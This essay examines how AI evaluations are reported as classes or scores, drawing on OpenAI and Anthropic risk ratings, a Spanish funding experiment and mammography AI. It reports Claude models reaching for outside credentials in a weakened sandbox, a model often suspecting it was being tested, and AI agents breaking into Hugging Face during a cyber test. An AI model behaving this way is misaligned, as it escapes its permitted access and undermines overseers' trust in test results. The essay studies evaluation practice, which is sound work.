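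The final rating came on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws. Experts also tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into complete attacks.

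The expert tests are the stronger evidence because the definition of Critical concerns unknown flaws in well-protected systems, which a benchmark of known flaws can only approximate. A perfect score, like a top class, also cannot show how much harder a test the model could have passed.

OpenAI released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level and described stronger protections against harmful use. In practice, the Critical rating set conditions on the release but did not prevent it.

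In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as work to come. OpenAI (2026) had added a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit new laws, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In November the company was still using High and Critical, and the contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) list separate biology evaluations for each threshold.

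By then, the top class in cybersecurity, Critical, already contained models with clearly different results. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports how often three of these models ran their own code on a target in an internal test with recent browser flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5 percent.

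If each figure came from 200 independent attempts, the difference between the two GPT-6.2 models would have a standard error of about 5 points, so their 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. The 22-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would be more than four standard errors. Repeated attempts on the same flaw are not independent, so the real errors are probably larger. The class hides both the larger gap, which a panel might care about, and the smaller one, which it should ignore.

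Other evidence makes the improvement look smaller. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that tests by the security firm Irregular showed no progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Thezvi also suggests that OpenAI may need a fifth cybersecurity level, now that its models have reached the top one. A new level would help only if OpenAI attached a new duty to it. Otherwise it would have the same fault as "low" and "medium", and it would add nothing to the success rates, which already show the progress.

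Models in the same class do not always get the same safeguards. OpenAI treated Sol, Terra and Luna, the three versions of GPT-5.6, as High in both cybersecurity and biology, but adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities. Being classed as High meant that each model needed protection, and OpenAI used more detailed evidence to decide how much. An expert panel given only the class could not have made that decision.

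In 2026, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol did not. The evaluations included finding out why research experiments had failed, writing faster code for an OpenAI chip, and training a small language model to a set standard in less time. Thezvi notes that the two models were very close on one index of general capability, although they differed substantially on several other tests. A panel that sees only "High" and "not High" cannot tell how far apart the models are, or that the gap depends on the test.

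### Anthropic's risk label and its test rates

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a verbal rating of what it calls alignment risk, the risk that a model will cause catastrophic harm by acting against its developers' intentions. The rating summarises an argument that draws on tests, monitoring and experience with the model, and seems to have no numerical thresholds.

Two of Anthropic's ratings, in November and June 2026, appear to contradict the test results. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, the model used credentials or files from outside in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

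Mythos 5 had the better label, although these rates alone would suggest the worse one. The summary of its system card, the report that accompanies a model's release, first described the alignment risk as low, but on 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match the detailed assessment.

| Model | Anthropic's risk label | Rate in the weakened sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | very low | 39% |
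| Mythos 5.2 | low | 3.1% |

Between the two models, the risk label became one class worse while the rate fell to about a twelfth. Anthropic raised the label from very low to low with Mythos 5.1, explaining that it had become less certain after the disclosure of incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The label rose because of this uncertainty, not because tests had shown that the new model behaved worse.

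The label is a judgment about catastrophic harm in real use, and it takes into account what Anthropic does not know. The rate measures how often one kind of behaviour occurs under artificial conditions. A panel deciding whether to allow Mythos 5.2 into a hospital network needs something like the label, because no single test covers everything that could go wrong there. It would need the rate to find out whether Anthropic's training reduced this particular behaviour.

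A panel that saw only the two labels would conclude that Mythos 5.2 is more dangerous than Mythos 5, while one that saw only the two rates might conclude that it is twelve times safer. Either conclusion could be misleading, and the second does not follow from the rates, because harm in real use need not fall in proportion to one test result. Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the model recognising the test.

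A reader can judge the size of a difference from the rates but not from the labels. Even if Anthropic had used only 50 independent scenarios, the gap between 39 and 3.1 percent would be nearly five standard errors. Another Claude model, Opus 5.5, had a rate of 3.3 percent, which would take a very large number of scenarios to distinguish from 3.1.

Nobody can do this calculation with "low" and "very low". Readers also can't tell from a single word that it is a mistake. Until the correction in June, people who read only the summary of the Mythos 5 system card had the wrong class. A wrong percentage might have looked odd beside the other results.

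Anthropic has sometimes had to add a comparison because the class was too wide. In its assessment of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, it called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 similarly rates alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Without these comparisons, a panel would have seen no change in either case.

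An assessment can also rely mainly on comparison with another model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argues that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as very low risk, and that it has no new worrying tendencies. (Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model.) This reasoning is easy to follow, but it makes the assessment of Opus 5 depend on that of Fable 5. If Anthropic later becomes less certain about one model, it has reason to reconsider the other, and a panel that received the two labels separately would not know that.

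### Scales built from ratings: CORE-MD and Impact-AI

Some assessments have no cardinal score at any stage. The CORE-MD score, which a European research consortium proposed for medical devices that use AI, is the sum of several ordinal ratings. It ranges from 4 to 12 and indicates how much clinical evidence a manufacturer should provide. Because the result leads to a specific demand, a regulator can argue about whether each total calls for the right amount of evidence, which is more useful than arguing about whether a device is "really" intermediate.

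But the total is not a cardinal score, and devices with the same total can have very different problems. Four ratings from 1 to 3, for example, would produce the same range of 4 to 12, and 19 of the 81 possible patterns would add up to 8. A device with four middling ratings would total 8, and so would one with two of the worst ratings and two of the best. Only one pattern gives 4 and only one gives 12, so readers can infer the least about the individual ratings from totals in the middle.

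Near a boundary, a disagreement about a single rating can change how much evidence the manufacturer needs. If the evidence requirements increased at a total of 9, a device with a total of 8 would need more evidence if one assessor raised one rating by one step. Publishing the separate ratings beside the total would let a panel see which judgment the decision depended on.

In the Impact-AI method, which Züger, State and Winter use in their audits of AI projects, auditors interview the people involved and then rate the project on 32 criteria, each with one of five traffic-light colours. They do not combine the ratings into a total. The interviews have 218 questions, so each colour summarises about seven answers on average. The auditors choose the colour whose description fits best, without using numerical cut points.

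When an auditor assigns a yellow rating directly from an interview, the panel has no earlier number to request. The auditor could produce one, for example by rating privacy from 0 to 100, but the extra digits might be mostly noise.

The 32 colours together can also convey much more than one overall label. Each of five equally common colours carries 2.3 bits, so all 32 could carry up to 74 bits, compared with 1.6 for a single label from three classes. The real figure is lower, because a project that does well on one criterion will often do well on related ones. If a project is green on privacy and red on its effects on workers, the panel can see both results and invite the right specialist, whereas an overall rating of yellow would hide the problem.

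The colours don't show how close a project came to the next colour. Two projects might both be yellow on transparency, one because of a small gap in its documentation and the other because it barely avoided red. Auditors can learn the difference from the interviews and preserve it by writing down the reasons for each colour. Ranking many projects would still be hard, because a panel would have to decide how much a red on one criterion counts against several yellows on others.

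### Whether the classes changed any decisions

Decisions that followed a class are easy to find, but showing that the class caused them is much harder. OpenAI's response to Astra is the best documented case. In August 2026 the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also strengthened its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

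OpenAI attributes the slowdown to the possible Critical rating, to rapid progress in its research, and to an incident shortly before in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Only some measures have a clearer link to the rating. For example, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra with tools after deciding on 7 August that the model might be Critical. Even in that case, the test results alone might have led to the same decision if the framework had contained no classes.

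Working systems rarely have a comparison group like the one in the loan experiment. OpenAI made one decision about Astra, with both the class and the detailed results available. Canada's peer reviewers can also consult both the score and the level. When readers have both a class and the detail behind it, we can't tell from their decisions which one they used or what they would have done without it.

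The published record can also be missing evidence of a class's effect. A Canadian department that expects a Level III rating may simplify the system early on or abandon the project. The public would then see a Level II system that seems never to have been close to Level III, or, if the project was abandoned, might see nothing. Counting the published assessments at each level would miss both effects.

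Canada's scores allow a better test than most scales do. Researchers could compare systems just below and just above the line between Levels I and II, such as those with final scores of 24 and 27 percent. These systems should be similar apart from their legal requirements, so a clear difference in later complaints or errors would suggest that the requirements matter. It would not show that peer review was responsible, because other duties may change at the same line.

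The comparison also works only if departments do not adjust their scores to land on one side of the cut point. Since they score themselves, some may look for a few more mitigation points when their system is slightly above it. An unusually large number of assessments with a mitigation score of exactly 62, and very few with 61, would be a sign of this.

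## Studies of experts who were given AI evaluations

Unlike the Canadian and OpenAI assessments, a test by Spain's innovation agency, CDTI, had a comparison group. The agency tested AI evaluations on applications to Neotec, a programme that funds young technology companies. According to Apolitical's *The Neotec Shadow Experiment*, legal restrictions prevented the agency from randomising real funding decisions, so it ran a parallel test that began only after it had decided on the 2025 applications.

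### The Neotec experiment

CDTI's *Shadow Experiment Neotec* (2026) reports that 116 people made 828 evaluations of 348 proposals. Of the evaluators, 30 were external experts in social impact, 52 were volunteers from the agency who do not usually work on Neotec, and 34 were the agency's experienced Neotec evaluators.

The AI system first used a predictive model to read parts of each anonymised business plan and score the project's likely social impact. Google's language model Gemini then took that score as correct and wrote a text to support it. The researchers randomly assigned one of two styles. The neutral text listed evidence from the proposal without judging it, while the evaluative text presented the same evidence in persuasive language.

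In *Do AI-Generated Assessments Affect Social Impact Scoring by Human Evaluators?* (Banal-Estañol, 2025), external experts and volunteers scored a proposal from 1 to 10, read the AI's text on the next page and could then change their score. The Neotec evaluators mostly started from scores they had recently given in the real funding round.

| Evaluators | Scores changed after neutral text | Scores changed after evaluative text | People who changed at least one score |
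|---|---|---|---|
| External experts | 12% | 33% | 80% |
| Agency volunteers | 22% | 26% | 65% |
| Neotec evaluators | 8% | 9% | 25% |
| All | 14% | 24% | not reported |

The style of the text affected the external experts most, and they are the group most like an invited expert panel. It made almost no difference to the Neotec evaluators. This may be because experience had made them harder to persuade, or because they had already committed to their scores in a real competition. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

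When evaluators changed a score, they moved it in the AI's direction about 90 percent of the time (77 percent for the Neotec evaluators). They changed scores more often when the AI suggested a lower one (25 percent) than when it suggested a higher one (14 percent). The next table shows the average changes in points, which are small, probably because they include the many unchanged scores.

| Situation | Neutral text | Evaluative text |
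|---|---|---|
| AI suggested a lower score | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| AI suggested a higher score | +0.05 | +0.4 |
| Large gap between AI and evaluator | +0.30 | +0.59 |
| Small gap between AI and evaluator | +0.14 | +0.26 |
| AI was right | +0.33 | +0.54 |
| AI was wrong | +0.12 | +0.28 |

In the last four rows, a plus sign seems to mean a move towards the AI's score. CDTI counted the AI as right if its score was closer than the evaluator's to the project's actual results. Evaluators changed 25 percent of their scores when the AI was right and 16 percent when it was wrong, so CDTI concludes that evaluators could tell good advice from bad.

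Evaluators changed 25 percent of scores when the gap between their score and the AI's was larger than average, and 14 percent when it was smaller. Some of them may have been correcting their own extreme scores without judging the AI's advice, since an evaluator who gives an extreme score is likely to be far from both the AI's score and the actual result.

Persuasive wording moved evaluators a further 0.21 points towards the AI's advice when it was right and a further 0.16 points when it was wrong. Evaluators moved nearly three times as far towards right advice as towards wrong advice when the text was neutral, but only about twice as far when it was persuasive. In Guo and colleagues' terms, persuasion made people rely on the AI more but did little to help them choose when to rely on it.

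### Whether the AI made the scores more accurate

CDTI compared the evaluators' ranking of projects with a ranking by results, using end-of-project surveys that companies had completed for 279 applications approved between 2021 and 2023. The score for agreement runs from 0 (one ranking is the reverse of the other) to 100 (the two are identical).

Before they saw the AI's text, the three groups scored between 37 and 39. Random guessing would score about 33. In a long list of n projects, a project's two ranks differ by n/2 on average if one ranking reverses the other, and by n/3 if one ranking is random. A random ranking therefore scores 1 − (1/3)/(1/2), or one third of the maximum. So the evaluators predicted the survey results only slightly better than chance, and the external experts did no better than the agency's own staff.

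With the AI's help, the external experts and the volunteers reached 41 or 42. The Neotec evaluators went from 33 to 43, but this is based on only 31 proposals, because most of those they reviewed were from 2025 and had no results yet. CDTI calls the improvement modest. It also found the AI's own scores slightly more accurate than the evaluators'.

All these figures depend on companies' own survey answers. The surveys covered different aspects of social impact from those evaluators scored, and CDTI had used the same surveys as a reference when it built the AI system. The AI may therefore have been better at predicting survey answers without being better at judging social impact. Outcomes were also available only for funded projects, which probably differ less from one another than all the applications do.

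Some people change their scores on a second look even without new information. To measure this, the researchers planned to tell evaluators that a few proposals had no AI assessment and let them revise their scores anyway. CDTI gives no separate result for these proposals, so it is unclear how many of the changes the AI caused. This does not affect the comparison of the two styles, because the researchers assigned them at random.

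The experiment tested wording and did not compare classes with scores. No group received the label "low", "intermediate" or "high", and neither CDTI nor Banal-Estañol says whether evaluators saw the AI's number beside its text. "High" is an evaluative word, so a label might persuade external experts in the same way, but nobody tested this.

Collecting scores let the researchers detect small revisions, most of which they would have missed if evaluators had answered in three classes. With cut points between 3 and 4 and between 7 and 8, only two of the nine possible one-point increases would have changed the class.

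Longer explanations can also make experts more critical, and they give sceptical experts reasoning to check, which a class alone does not. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) reports a field experiment with people who screened innovations. Those who engaged more deeply with the AI's recommendations to fail an entry on objective criteria overruled them more often, especially when the AI gave a narrative explanation.

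Explanations can also help with other tasks. In Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, a funder describes showing AI reports to decision makers shortly before they settled a shortlist. The reports informed decisions on marginal proposals and later helped staff find suitable reviewers and prepare interview questions. The funder had no comparison group, but a label would have been of little use in preparing interview questions.

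### Experts in the AI policy studies

In the two studies of AI policy by Barnett and colleagues, the experts were members of the research team. The first study, from 2025, began with lay people's ratings of harms in short stories about AI and the media. Barnett and colleagues ranked the harms by a weighted average in which severity counted most. One of them, a policy expert, then considered which harms new policies could realistically reduce, and swapped three of the top ten for others from the top twenty. Biased coverage, a lack of fact-checking and overreliance on AI replaced clickbait, changing job roles and opinion monopolies.

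Because the expert worked from a ranked list instead of classes, it was clear that the three replacements ranked lower and that the expert chose them for a practical reason. If all twenty harms had been labelled "high", nobody could have seen that the expert had overruled the lay people's order.

Next, 40 lay people suggested responses to the ten harms, which the researchers condensed into 228 measures. Another 86 people rated each measure's priority as low, medium or high and their agreement with it from 1 to 7. The researchers coded the priority ratings as 1, 2 and 3 and averaged them. About 48 percent of the priority ratings were high, 33 percent medium and 19 percent low, so the average was 2.28.

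An average of 2 could mean that everyone chose "medium" or that half chose "low" and half "high". The researchers therefore also reported how much people's agreement ratings varied. "News publishers should limit the use of AI in journalism" had a high average priority of 2.62, but the standard deviation of its agreement ratings was 2.22, compared with an average of 1.5 across all measures. The researchers labelled every measure above 1.5 as "lower consensus".

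GPT-4o then condensed the results into one-page fact sheets for policymakers, highlighting high-priority and low-consensus measures. One expert on the team checked the sheets, but the researchers did not test them with policymakers.

In the 2026 study, Barnett and colleagues used language models to estimate how much different combinations of measures would reduce a harm, without asking people to rate each combination. Political manipulation alone had about 2 billion possible combinations, so a search algorithm tried only a small share of them and built new combinations mainly from the more successful ones. One model rewrote a story about a harm as if certain measures were in force. Another rated the severity and magnitude of the harm in both versions from 1 to 5, where magnitude means the number of people affected. The reduction in harm was

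0.65 × the fall in severity + 0.35 × the fall in magnitude,

averaged over three stories. If severity fell from 4 to 2.5 and magnitude from 4 to 3, for example, the reduction would be 1.325. Plausibility served only as a filter, which excluded a set of measures if the story scored below 3.

Ratings by OpenAI's o3-mini had a correlation with lay people's ratings of 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude and 0.62 for plausibility. Two Claude models tested in its place gave consistently lower scores, but the differences in score between the original and rewritten stories did not change significantly. The lower scores are a serious problem for classes with fixed cut points, because switching models could move many harms from "high" to "intermediate" even if both models' scores showed the same benefit from each policy.

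The four expert researchers rated the cost of each measure as low (possible within existing budgets), moderate (some new or reallocated money) or high (substantial new money or major changes). They could also call a measure nonviable, and one such vote excluded it. When the search ignored cost, 67 percent of the runs selected at least one measure that an expert had rejected as legally or technically impossible.

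The researchers added up the cost codes of the measures in a set, so three low-cost measures counted the same as one high-cost measure, even though the three might need no new money. They acknowledge that the scale is coarse and mixes legal, political and technical viability, and describe it as a proof of concept. They chose simple scales for the lay people because these are familiar, and accept that they cannot capture every nuance of a person's judgment.

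The search used numbers throughout, so the trade-offs are visible. When only harm reduction counted, the search selected 11 measures on average, and severity fell by 1.76 and magnitude by 1.60. When harm, cost and public support had equal weight, it usually selected one measure, and severity fell by 1.28 and magnitude by 1.08. By the formula above, that one measure achieved about 71 percent of the larger set's reduction. A policymaker who saw only that both options had a "high" effect would not see this difference.

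Neither study shows whether experts make better use of classes or scores. In the 2026 study, the experts' cost ratings did not depend on the AI's ratings of harm. The researchers give no reason to prefer either format for a future panel and recommend testing the method with real policymakers.

### Low, intermediate and high suspicion in mammography

Radiologists regularly receive AI evaluations grouped into classes when they screen for breast cancer, and later tests show which women had cancer. MammoScreen, a product that helps them read mammograms, scores each examination from 1 to 10. It shows scores from 1 to 4 in green as low suspicion, 5 and 6 in yellow as intermediate, and 7 to 10 in red as high. The number shows where an examination lies within its class.

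The software marks suspicious areas only at scores of 5 or higher. The company says this is because more than 2 percent of findings in the yellow and red classes are cancer. By its own figures, about 1 in 100 yellow examinations and 1 in 9 red ones involve cancer, so for whole examinations the claim is true of the two classes combined but not of yellow alone.

Other products place their cut points differently. *Real world evidence supports robustness of AI categories for screening mammography* (Haslam, 2023) describes a system with four classes, from minimal to high, containing about 25, 50, 20 and 5 percent of mammograms. A third system, Transpara, aims to give each score from 1 to 10 to a tenth of examinations, according to *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*. Its score is therefore closer to a rank than to a cardinal score, so the step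 from 9 to 10 need not add the same risk as the step from 3 to 4.

In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, a 2019 study, normal examinations were spread fairly evenly over the ten scores, but most cancers had a score of 10, so the risk was heavily concentrated at the top. The table groups the scores into three classes.

| AI score | Share of normal examinations | Share of examinations with cancer |
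|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | about 40% | 4.9% |
| 5 to 9 | about 50% | 22.6% |
| 10 | about 10% | 72.5% |

The ratio of cancers to normal examinations rises roughly fourfold from the low class to the intermediate class, and sixteenfold from the intermediate class to the high class. The labels "low", "intermediate" and "high" make these two steps look similar in size.

A top score does not mean that cancer is likely. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* covered 1,254 cancers and 13,646 negative examinations. The AI gave the top score of 10 to 92.7 percent of the cancers found by screening, 40 percent of those that appeared between screenings, and 9.1 percent of the negative examinations. If 7 in every 1,000 women screened had cancer, with the same mix of cancers, about 6 women with cancer and 90 without it would get a 10, so the chance of cancer in the top class would be around 1 in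 17.

Radiologists often have good reason to disagree with a high AI score. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence* describes a review of cancer-free mammograms with AI scores in the top 5 percent. Radiologists judged 56 of 60 examinations negative when they had earlier mammograms for comparison. When they had no earlier mammograms, they judged 35 of another 60 negative and most of the rest probably benign. The two sets may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that experts need to weigh an evaluation against what else they know.

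The best evidence that classes can be useful in screening comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the examinations that the AI classed as low or intermediate risk, and two read the high-risk ones, all with the AI's support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the trial randomised 105,915 women and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with this method, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every examination without AI. The workload fell by 44 percent, with no significant rise in false alarms.

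The classes worked well in MASAI because they decided how many radiologists would read each examination. That decision needed only one cut point, since low and intermediate examinations both got one reader. But MASAI compared an entire new workflow with the old one, so it cannot show whether radiologists would have found more or fewer cancers if they had seen a finer score instead of a class.

None of these mammography studies made that comparison. In *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*, radiologists gave their own judgments both as one of five standard classes and as a score from 1 to 100, with cut points at 20, 40, 60 and 80. Comparing the two could show how much detail the radiologists' classes leave out. But the study varied whether radiologists had the AI's help, not whether its advice came as a class or a score.

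The closest direct test is Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment with loan specialists, in which a two-class message with a well-chosen cut point worked better than the full score. Both kinds of mistake counted equally in that experiment, but in screening, missing a cancer is far worse than a false alarm. A cut point at a 2 percent chance of cancer makes sense if missing a cancer is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary second look. Dreyfuss and Hoong also found that less experienced specialists gained more from the AI, so a format that helps trainees might do little for senior radiologists.

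Raw scores have problems too. Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Is a score enough?*, point out that every company has its own scale, and that a software update can turn a 3 into a 2 for the same image. Radiologists may also disagree about which score justifies a biopsy, and usually don't know how common each score is among their own patients.

Bernstein and colleagues propose showing two error rates beside each score, calculated from the hospital's past cases. In their example, 98 percent of the examinations that score 0.2 or higher are false alarms, and 0.24 percent of those below 0.2 contain a missed cancer. They hypothesize that these figures would make radiologists more accurate and more consistent, and suggest an experiment to test this.

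### Why fewer classes produce more agreement

Studies of AI evaluations often report the percentage of ratings on which experts and the AI agree. This percentage depends heavily on the number of classes. Merging two neighbouring classes can raise it but never lower it, because every pair of ratings that matched before still matches, and some pairs that differed may now match too.

Suppose an expert and an AI always score a system 10 points apart on a scale from 0 to 100. Either score may be higher, and the lower one is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 90. The table shows how often they would choose the same class.

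| Number of equal classes | Same class | Agreement expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 50% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 78% | 34% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 56% | 20% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0% | 10% | −0.12 |

The expert's and the AI's scores are the same number of points apart in every row. With ten classes, each 10 points wide, a cut point always lies between the two scores, so the expert and the AI never agree on the class. With two classes, the single cut point seldom lies between the scores, so they usually agree.

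Cohen's kappa is a common correction for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance is useful, but in this example kappa still rises from −0.12 to 0.78 as the number of classes falls. The four experts who rated the cost of AI policies had an average kappa of 0.48 on a scale with four options. A panel with a kappa of 0.6 on a yes-or-no question would not necessarily judge costs more consistently than they did.

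Chance agreement is even higher when one class is very common. MammoScreen classes about 77 percent of examinations as low, 20 percent as intermediate and 3 percent as high. Two readers who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree 63 percent of the time, mostly because both would often choose "low". They would agree on "high", the class that matters most, in only about 1 in 1,000 examinations.

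An experiment by the investment firm Better Society Capital shows another way agreement can mislead. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, three of the firm's staff describe how employees and an AI research tool rated 45 start-ups from 1 to 4 on three aspects of social impact. Employees then reviewed the 72 pairs of ratings, out of 135, on which they and the AI had disagreed, and settled on final scores. The AI's original ratings matched the final scores in 81 percent of cases, and the employees' in 64 percent.

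The employees could see the AI's assessments when they chose the final scores, so this result doesn't clearly show that the AI's ratings were better. If they left the other 63 ratings unchanged, they sided with the AI in at least 46 of the 72 disagreements and with their own first rating in about 23. Some of the changes in the AI's favor were probably corrections, since it had consulted far more sources. In other cases, a confident explanation may have persuaded the employees, as the evaluative text persuaded the external experts in Spain. The firm estimates that 10 to 20 percent of the AI's assessments contained invented facts, and warns that staff might come to trust the AI over their own judgment.

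To find out whether the AI was more accurate, the firm would need final scores from people who had not seen either set of ratings, or later evidence of each start-up's impact. It could also report how far apart the ratings were. When the AI gives a 4, an employee's 3 counts as a mismatch in the percentage, just as a 1 does. With scores from 0 to 100, the average difference in points would show how close the ratings were, and it would not change if someone later sorted the scores into classes.

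## Alternatives that keep the number: intervals, threshold probabilities and distributions

A panel can work with the scores if it can also see how far each one may be from the true value. The table shows the six systems in four formats that include this uncertainty, again with a standard error of 5 and cut points at 33 and 67. The last column comes from a quantile dotplot, which shows the possible true values of a score as 20 equally likely dots.

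| System | Score with 95% interval | Score with class | Chance that the true impact exceeds 67 | Dots above 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 (2 to 22) | 12, low | almost 0% | 0 of 20 |
| B | 31 (21 to 41) | 31, low | almost 0% | 0 of 20 |
| C | 35 (25 to 45) | 35, intermediate | almost 0% | 0 of 20 |
| D | 64 (54 to 74) | 64, intermediate | 27% | 5 of 20 |
| E | 69 (59 to 79) | 69, high | 66% | 13 of 20 |
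| F | 97 (87 to 100) | 97, high | almost 100% | 20 of 20 |

As before, these figures are based on the assumptions that the errors are normally distributed and that nobody knows anything else about the systems. Each system's possible true values therefore form a bell curve centred on its score.

Prior information would change the probabilities. If the panel regards the six systems as typical, it should suspect that scores far from the average are partly error, which lowers D's chance to about 25 percent and E's to about 62 percent. The change would be larger if the scores were less reliable. The normal curve is also inaccurate near the ends of the scale. It gives F a 27 percent chance of an impossible true value above 100, so the table cuts F's interval off at 100. An evaluator with many scores like F's needs a distribution that ends at 100.

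### The score with an interval

Intervals show the distances between scores, which classes hide. The panel can see that C and D are far apart and that D and E could easily have the same true value. But the panel has to know what each interval represents. Kay, Kola and colleagues, in *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016), warn that an error bar can stand for a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95 percent confidence interval. A bar from 59 to 69 spans one standard error on each side of D's score, and such bars cover the true value only 68 percent of the time. A reader who takes it for a 95 percent interval will think the score is twice as precise as it is.

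Many readers also don't realize that two results can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap. The intervals for A and B overlap between 21 and 22, but the scores differ by 19 points, or 2.7 standard errors of the difference. If the true scores were equal, a gap this large would arise less than 1 percent of the time.

Some readers misunderstand what the interval represents. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from weather forecasts, where people take the lower end of the range for a day's high temperature to be the day's low. A panel could similarly read "54 to 74" as the impact on the least and most affected users, although it describes uncertainty about one overall value.

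An interval also doesn't show how likely each value inside it is, so readers have to imagine this themselves. Under a normal curve, D's true value is about seven times as likely to be near 64 as near 54 or 74. Earlier research found that people's beliefs about climate change and gun laws influenced how they pictured the distribution behind a range. A panel member who already distrusts D's developer may therefore focus on 74.

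Giving a range lowered trust only slightly in experiments with the public, which may reassure evaluators who worry that admitting uncertainty will make a panel trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one text, some participants read only that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. In a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, a range made the unemployment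 rate seem less certain but did not significantly change trust.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from a larger study during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale but did not significantly affect trust in the people who produced it.

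People's reactions vary around these averages. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports that in one series of studies 25 to 49 percent of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups about breast screening, less-educated women found a confidence interval confusing, while more-educated women wanted patients to see it. Specialists probably react more like the second group, but all these studies tested the public.

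A bigger problem for a panel is that readers pay little attention to the width of a range. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width, people's sense of the number's uncertainty did not change significantly. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, with 2,309 people in the UK, participants who saw "range between 439 and 698" beside an estimate of 555 daily deaths thought the estimate no more uncertain than those who saw 555 alone. A panel might therefore treat "64 (54 to 74)" and "64 (44 to 84)" as equally dependable.

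### The score with its class beside it

Printing "64, intermediate" keeps the score and tells the reader roughly where it lies on the scale. This format requires the least work from a panel, and the label may lead readers to give the score more weight, as in the health care experiments by Peters and colleagues. But the format doesn't show that a label could be wrong.

Colour can cause further misunderstandings. *The Impact of Color-Coded Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* reports an experiment in which people decided whether to take shelter. Some saw the usual warning, an outlined area on a map, and others saw one of four formats that showed how likely a tornado was. All four improved people's understanding of the likelihood and increased their trust. But compared with people who saw only numbers, those who saw colour overestimated the likelihood and tended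 to confuse it with severity. A panel that sees E's score printed in red could similarly take the colour as a sign of strong evidence.

An evaluator can improve this format by adding the chance that the label is correct. D then becomes "64, intermediate (73 percent)" and E becomes "69, high (66 percent)". A and F would get almost 100 percent, so the panel could see which labels to question.

### The chance of crossing a threshold

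An exceedance probability is the chance that a true value lies above a stated threshold. It accounts for the width of the error, which readers of intervals tend to ignore. If D's score stayed at 64 but its standard error doubled from 5 to 10, the chance that its true value exceeds 67 would rise from 27 to 38 percent.

This format suits what LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, calls a cost-loss decision, in which someone either pays for a precaution or risks a larger loss. The precaution is worthwhile on average if the probability of the loss is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss. Suppose an audit costs $250,000 and would prevent a loss of $1 million if a system's true impact exceeds 67. The panel should then audit D, E and F, because each has more than a 25 percent chance of exceeding 67. This is the same rule as for the earlier safeguards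 panel. If the audit cost $500,000, the threshold would be 50 percent, and the panel should audit only E and F.

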